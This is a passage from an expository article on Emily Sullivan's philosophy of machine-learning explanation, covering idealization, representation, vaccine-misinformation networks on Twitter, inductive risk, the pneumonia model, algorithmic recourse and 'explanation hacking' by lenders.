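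The underlying problem was still open in late 2026. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) describes a choice between explanations faithful to the model that no one can use and explanations people like that have little to do with what the model did. Tekkesinoglu (2026), in *When Explanations Deceive*, distinguishes intentional from unintentional deception. Sullivan's test can detect both, because an explanation can fail it even if nobody meant to mislead.

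This defence of idealized explanations mostly fits the 2019 paper. In both papers, a false assumption is harmless when it doesn't change the relevant result, and researchers establish this by checking it against something more accurate. An explanation can pass that check even if its false assumptions are there only for convenience.

In *SIDEs*, Sullivan calls the gas law's distortions "permanent fixtures" and says that the idealization captures difference-makers "that a more accurate alternative does not". This is hard to reconcile with Sullivan and Khalifa's earlier argument that the more accurate derivation gives the same information with more effort. Most likely, Sullivan was describing Strevens's view, which she borrows without proposing a theory of her own. Convenience also matters more for LIME than for gases, because a patient physicist can work through the virial equation, but the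 accurate alternative to LIME's explanation is the black box itself.

### Do machine learning models represent anything?

The model that LIME idealizes may itself idealize the world. In "Do Machine Learning Models Represent Their Targets?" (2023), Sullivan considers the objection that machine learning models differ too much from the things they model to represent them, and so cannot help anyone understand those things. For instance, the melanoma network takes in photographs shrunk to 299 by 299 pixels and processes them as lists of numbers.

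Sullivan replies that toy models also differ from their targets. No city resembles Schelling's checkerboard. On one account of representation, this doesn't matter as long as people have a key that turns facts about the model into true claims about the world. A colour negative of a photograph of Barack Obama looks less like him than the original does, but anyone who knows that the colours are inverted can learn the same things from it. Schelling's board always ends up segregated, and the key turns this into the weaker claim that a city whose residents have mild preferences is susceptible to segregation.

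For a neural network, the key has two parts. An interpretability method first has to identify the features the network relies on, and researchers then have to connect those features to the disease or other target. The first part depends on the kind of method that did badly in *SIDEs*, so opacity can still make the key hard to establish.

Sullivan suggests that readers who think representation requires similarity ask whether a model's idealizations fail, instead of whether the model resembles its target. Idealizations can enter at any stage, from the choice of data to the design of the network. Her example is a simple network design that treats its inputs as causally independent, even when one symptom causes another. Such a network can still learn that two symptoms matter in combination, so whether the idealization is harmful depends on the question. Sullivan leaves a full account of idealization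 failure for later work.

Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, also concludes that these models represent their targets and are best understood as highly idealized. Kieval (2026), in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, is more sceptical. Kieval agrees that idealization and interpretation are important, but observes that people who use a neural network rarely match its parts to parts of the world. They run the calculation and read off the answer, whereas Schelling knew what each coin stood for.

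Kieval makes an exception for networks whose designers build in knowledge of the subject. AlphaFold2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, is designed to encourage its estimated distances to obey the geometric rule that the direct distance between two amino acids cannot be longer than a detour through a third. This gives scientists some reason to think that the network has learned something about proteins, even if they cannot say what its parts mean. Kieval's objection seems to me a good reason not to treat all neural networks as toy models, but it does not rule out treating some of them that way.

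### The "Dangerous Toy" project

Sullivan's European Research Council project, "Machine Learning in Science and Society: A Dangerous Toy?", extends the comparison with the hypothesis that many machine learning models are toy models, including those that choose what people see on social media or estimate the risk that someone will commit a crime. According to the University of Edinburgh's *3-year Post-Doc in Philosophy of Science and Machine Learning*, the comparison shows both what people can learn from these models and an "enormous risk of overreliance".

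The project aims to identify puzzles that toy models and machine learning models share, develop a theory of what their idealizations do, and work out how to evaluate what people can learn from them. One postdoc will study what established toy models do for scientists, and how much representation, explanation and prediction matter when scientists use machine learning. According to the University of Edinburgh's *2-year Post-Doc in Philosophy of Science and Machine Learning*, another will develop a theory of the idealizations in explanation methods and ways to evaluate them. This would continue the work of *SIDEs*.

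The team was due to start around September 2026, so it is too early to expect much from it. The Centre for Technomoral Futures lists a related 2025 paper by Sullivan, "Value encroachment on scientific understanding and discovery".

Sullivan is also the third of 22 authors on *Large Physics Models* (Barman, Caron and colleagues, 2025), which proposes that physicists build their own large AI models. The paper doesn't specify who wrote which part. It calls for philosophers to work on these models alongside developers and evaluators. One question for the philosophers is whether such a model could itself understand physics or would only be a tool for people who do. The toy-model comparison does not settle this, because it concerns what people can learn by using a model.

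For the "Dangerous Toy" project, a doctoral student on the University of Edinburgh's *ERC PhD studentship* will study how machine learning models idealize social phenomena, and when this gets in the way of acceptable use. These questions are difficult to answer in fraud detection, for example. A model trained on past investigations may in effect assume that detected fraud is typical of all fraud. Physicists can check the ideal gas law against the virial equation, but a tax authority has no comparable record of undetected fraud to check its model against.

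## Social stakes: online testimony, costly errors and explanations for affected people

Most people cannot check for themselves whether a vaccine is safe, so they rely on what others tell them, which philosophers call testimony. Philosophers have mostly studied testimony between one speaker and one listener, but on social media a claim may pass through many strangers before it reaches someone. While at Delft, Sullivan studied these longer chains with the philosopher Mark Alfano and a group made up mostly of computer scientists, on a grant from the John Templeton Foundation. They wanted to know whether the shape of a network alone can show who in it is worth listening to.

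### Vaccine arguments on Twitter

In *Can Real Social Epistemic Networks Deliver the Wisdom of Crowds?*, Sullivan, Sondag and colleagues collected tweets about vaccine safety and drew a link from one account to another whenever the second retweeted the first. They took a retweet as a sign that someone had read a message and thought it worth sharing, whether or not they believed it.

The simplest way to measure an account's influence is to count the accounts that retweet it. PageRank, which Google developed to rank web pages, also weights those accounts by their own importance. A page's PageRank is roughly the probability that someone who clicks on links at random, and occasionally jumps to a random page, is on that page. One link from a major newspaper can therefore count for more than several from obscure blogs.

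The team ran this calculation in both directions. Following retweets back towards their origin gives high scores for "reach" to accounts whose messages spread widely. Following them forwards gives high scores for "receptivity" to accounts that draw on many messages. Other philosophers had found that PageRank can favour good information in idealized networks. If it did the same on Twitter, the accounts with the most reach should have been reliable.

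In both studies, the team removed every account with fewer than two links, and repeated this until no such accounts were left. About half a percent of the accounts remained. Researchers then read the tweets of these core accounts and labelled each account by hand.

| | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 5–11 March 2017 | March 2018 |
| Tweets collected | 60,230 | 167,521 |
| Core accounts | 185 | 888 |
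| Pro-vaccine | 91 | 549 |
| Anti-vaccine | 93 | 327 |
| Neutral or mixed | 1 | 12 |
| Accounts retweeting the average pro-vaccine account | 2.49 | 5.82 |
| Accounts retweeting the average anti-vaccine account | 8.69 | 17.42 |

The two camps hardly ever retweeted each other. To measure this, let p be the share of accounts in one camp and q the share outside it. If links formed at random, a fraction 2pq of them would cross the camp's boundary. If x is the fraction that actually cross, and x is less than 2pq, then

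degree of homophily = 1 − x/(4pq)

The result is 1 if no links cross and 0.5 if links cross as often as expected by chance. For the pro-vaccine camp in Study 1, p is 91/185, or 0.492, and q is 0.508, so about 50% of links would be expected to cross by chance. The team reported a degree of homophily of 0.993, so x is 0.007 × 4pq, or about 0.7% of links. The averages in the table imply roughly 1,040 links in all, so only about seven crossed. In Study 2, between 1.1% and 1.6% of links crossed, depending on which camp we start from, compared with 47% expected by chance.

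Anti-vaccine accounts had significantly more reach in both studies, and the same source of misinformation had the most reach of all both times. Some accounts with high reach did belong to real experts, including the president of a medical association, but nothing in the pattern of links separated them from the others. (Anti-vaccine accounts also had higher receptivity, though in Study 1 that difference was not statistically significant.)

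The team's abstract describes the camps as roughly equal in size, which is true only of Study 1. In Study 2, 62% of core accounts were pro-vaccine and 37% were against. The anti-vaccine accounts had more reach despite being outnumbered, and many of their opponents appeared to be paediatricians and other doctors. Dedication may explain their reach, since the most prominent anti-vaccine accounts posted about little else, and some seemed to belong to activists who believed that vaccines had harmed their children.

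These studies cover one very polarized topic on one platform, and PageRank might do better on a subject that divides people less. The researchers also treated pro-vaccine accounts as generally more reliable because of the scientific consensus, and did not check every claim. But in two networks the top-ranked source spreads misinformation, so a high rank does not guarantee reliability.

### Counting independent sources

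In 2020 the same team, Sullivan, Sondag and colleagues, looked for a better measure in *Vulnerability in Social Epistemic Networks*. They imagine a woman called Eva who asks four people a question and believes the majority. Three of them are repeating what they heard from a man called Luke. Eva thinks she has four sources, but she has two, and Luke effectively decides what she believes.

The team calls someone an (m,k)-observer if they hear from k sources and every pair of those sources is independent to degree m. Roughly, a higher m means that testimony must take more steps to get from one source to the other, or from a common source to both. A person's structural score is the largest m × k they achieve, and their "epistemic position" is that score multiplied by the number of different viewpoints among their sources. Someone with three sources, independent to degree three and covering two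 viewpoints, scores 3 × 3 × 2 = 18.

The team chose 18 as the threshold for a high position. In the Study 1 data, only 28 of the 185 accounts reached it, and 64 scored zero. The team also defined "epistemic security", which compares how much a few added links could improve someone's position with how much a few added or lost links could worsen it. They left measuring it on Twitter for later.

These scores are hard to interpret, partly because people read many things they never retweet, as the team acknowledges. A doctor who read medical journals all day and posted only original messages would score zero. Hearing a second viewpoint also doubles a person's score even if that viewpoint is false, because the team deliberately left reliability out of the measure. Their earlier paper warned that neutrality may be a vice when the evidence supports one side. The measure is therefore better at detecting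 people like Eva, who have fewer sources than they think, than at showing who is well informed.

### Higher stakes require more evidence

Believing the wrong account about vaccines or the wrong model can be dangerous. Inductive risk is the risk of harm from wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim. A regulator who wrongly declares a chemical safe may poison people, while one who wrongly declares it dangerous may cost a manufacturer money. Many philosophers conclude that the regulator should demand stronger evidence before calling the chemical safe.

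In *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models* (2022), Sullivan applies this to when a model can explain something. She had argued in 2019 that the network for inferring sexual orientation from faces gave no understanding because its link uncertainty was high. She now adds that overcoming link uncertainty takes more evidence when the stakes are higher. People have used theories that read character from faces to justify racism and eugenics, and gay people face discrimination throughout the world. On her view, researchers should therefore require more evidence before accepting this network's account of its target than they would for a harmless model.

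Higher stakes also require more transparency inside the model. Before researchers can compare a network's patterns with the world, they have to find out what those patterns are, and methods such as saliency maps can give misleading results. A rough check may be good enough for a network that reads handwritten numbers, but Sullivan thinks researchers studying the sexual-orientation network should use the most reliable method available, even if it takes much more computing power.

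The stakes can affect the choice of data too. Emma Pierson and colleagues studied racial bias in American police stops using officers' records of drivers' race. They suggested that asking drivers their race, or having someone else judge it from a licence photograph, might reduce errors. A wrong finding of no bias could prevent needed reforms. Sullivan argues that researchers cannot settle on scientific grounds alone which record is accurate, because any answer relies on a particular definition of race.

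### The pneumonia model

Sullivan (2022) discusses a medical example in *How Values Shape the Machine Learning Opacity Problem*. In the 1990s, researchers built several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat the others at home. An opaque neural network was the most accurate. But a model made of readable rules, trained on the same data, had learned that patients with asthma were at low risk.

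This was true of the patients in the data because hospitals sent people with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that few of them died. Sending them home would have taken that treatment away. The researchers inferred that the neural network had probably learned the same pattern, so they decided not to use the network. As far as Sullivan knew, nobody had applied explanation methods to the network to check.

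The case partly supports Sullivan's earlier view that the main obstacle to understanding is usually outside the model. To recognize the danger in the network's low scores for asthma patients, someone had to know how hospitals treat asthma. But the researchers knew to ask about asthma only because they could read the other model's rules. If they had only had the neural network, its accuracy on hospital records would not have warned them, since the pattern in those records was real. The network's opacity would have made the mistake much harder to find, though it did not make the network misleading.

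In her 2022 papers, Sullivan narrows the claim that opacity need not prevent understanding. She accepts that the limits of current explanation methods can be a barrier when a model has serious social implications, though not for some low-stakes models. This is a large qualification in practice, because people most want explanations in medicine, policing and lending.

The argument also depends on a premise Sullivan doesn't defend, that scientists cannot keep social values out of their judgments about evidence. Most philosophers of science accept it, but some, such as Gregor Betz, do not.

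### Recourse as advice

When a model rejects a loan application, the applicant usually wants to know what to do next. Algorithmic recourse grew out of a method that searches for small changes to an applicant's data that would reverse the decision, so many computer scientists treat recourse as a kind of explanation. In *From Explanation to Recommendation*, Sullivan and Verreault-Julien (2022) argue that recourse is instead a kind of recommendation, because people can have either recourse or an explanation without the other.

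If a lender refuses a loan mainly because of the applicant's age, "You would have got the loan if you were younger" may explain the refusal, but the applicant can't act on it. "Pay off some of your debt" may be good advice even though age counted far more heavily. Recourse methods, which tell people what they could change to get a different decision, leave out features that people cannot change, such as race, and these are often the features that reveal discrimination. A lender that offers only recourse could therefore hide a biased model without telling the applicant anything false.

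Sullivan and Verreault-Julien use the capability approach, which the economist Amartya Sen first developed, to explain what makes recourse good advice. On this approach, we judge how well off people are by what they are really able to do and be, instead of by their income or how satisfied they feel. Two people with the same income can differ in what they are able to do if one has depression and needs more support to get the same things done. Telling someone to get another degree provides no recourse if that person has no real opportunity to study.

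Many recourse algorithms estimate how hard a change would be from statistics about how a feature varies across people, which ignores differences in people's circumstances. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien suggest offering several options that take different amounts of time and resources. A parent might manage one now and another only when the children are older. In a survey they cite, only 16 of 60 recourse algorithms tried to produce varied advice. They also warn that too many options can overwhelm people, and they leave it to user studies to find the best number.

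Knowing more about each applicant would make the advice more accurate, but many people would not want to tell a bank about their depression. Varied options are useful partly because applicants can choose among them without explaining why.

### How a true explanation can serve the decision-maker

The 2022 paper assumed that recourse is worth having. In *Explanation Hacking* (2024), Sullivan and Atoosa Kasirzadeh argued that recourse has ethical downsides, and that explanations of AI decisions should aim at understanding instead.

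The phrase "explanation hacking" recalls p-hacking, in which a researcher analyses the same data in many ways and reports only the analysis that gives a statistically significant result. Reporting only that analysis is misleading even though every calculation may be correct. Someone explaining a decision has a similar choice, because many changes could have reversed it.

Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan to a 65-year-old, but would have approved a younger applicant with the same debt, or the same applicant with less debt. If the bank mentions only the debt, it gives the applicant something to work on, may gain a safer customer, and avoids an argument about age discrimination. The applicant may spend a year paying off the debt without learning that age also affected the decision and that they could have contested it.

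Companies have an incentive to choose explanations in this way. In her chapter on values and opacity, Sullivan points out that Amazon can test which explanation of a product recommendation leads people to buy more. If persuasion is the only aim, the explanation doesn't have to be accurate. Explanation hacking is harder to catch than an inaccurate explanation, because checking whether each statement is true won't expose it.

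Scientists guard against p-hacking by pre-registration, committing to an analysis before they see the results. A bank could likewise commit to a rule for choosing explanations before it makes any decisions. This would stop it from picking the most convenient explanation for each applicant, but someone would still have to check that the rule was not designed to suit the bank.

Alfano, Sullivan's co-author on the Twitter studies, has a more favourable view of recourse. He and the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian argued that recourse helps people carry out long-term plans. Someone may need a loan to buy a car, the car to take a better job, and the job to support a family. In a 2023 summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Alfano wrote that people need to understand a decision and, "perhaps even more so", to know what would reverse it.

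That order of priorities seems reasonable for a person who needs a car next month. But a bank can both give advice and disclose the main reason for its decision. The case against recourse is strongest when the bank gives advice instead of that reason.

The philosophers Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg argue that a general right to an explanation is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted, according to *Paper in Philosophy and Phenomenological Research (2025)*, a notice from MINT, a research group with which both are affiliated. They accept that explanations sometimes matter morally. Their position would conflict with Sullivan and Kasirzadeh's only if Sullivan and Kasirzadeh held that every automated decision calls for an explanation. The view that explanations should aim at understanding does not require this.

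### How much an affected person needs to understand

The explanation a person needs also depends on the setting. Sullivan compares COMPAS, a program that American courts have used in sentencing and parole decisions, with an imaginary program that predicts cancer. Both use people's postcodes. A doctor can reasonably tell a patient to have extra screening because the patient lives on an old toxic waste site where cancer is common. A judge who refuses parole because many people from the prisoner's postcode reoffend has given the wrong kind of reason, even if the statistic is correct. The prisoner can fairly object that the decision should depend on what this particular prisoner would do.

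Sullivan thinks the stakes affect how much someone has to know to understand something. She draws on pragmatic encroachment, the view that practical stakes help determine whether a person knows something. Someone who must not be late for a meeting may need better evidence to know when the train leaves than someone with nowhere to be. For understanding, Sullivan suggests counting how many questions a person can answer about what would have happened if things had been different, and requiring more answers when the stakes are higher.

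In Sullivan's example, Zoe and Thijs use the same housing website, which tells them it chose their listings based on what "users like you" wanted. Zoe needs an apartment quickly and knows that such systems can discriminate by race or nationality. Thijs has at least six months to find one, doesn't know about the problem and doesn't belong to a group it usually affects. Sullivan holds that Zoe has to know more than Thijs about how the website groups its users before we can say she understands her recommendations.

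It sounds odd to say that Thijs understands the website and Zoe does not when both know the same things about it. Zoe may just have more reason to want a better understanding. Sullivan can reply that understanding comes in degrees, and that Zoe and Thijs understand the website equally well. The stakes change only the threshold at which we say that someone understands, much as the height that counts as tall is different for basketball players and jockeys. This makes the view more plausible but also more modest, since it is then only about when we use the word "understand".

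Sullivan's "Value encroachment on scientific understanding and discovery" extends this theme to science. Technomoral Futures' *The way that AI technology mediates knowledge* lists the paper as forthcoming in *Philosophical Studies*. If the reasoning about Zoe and Thijs also holds for scientists, researchers who use an opaque network to study schizophrenia would need to know more about the network before they could claim to understand their findings than astronomers who use an equally opaque one to sort galaxies.
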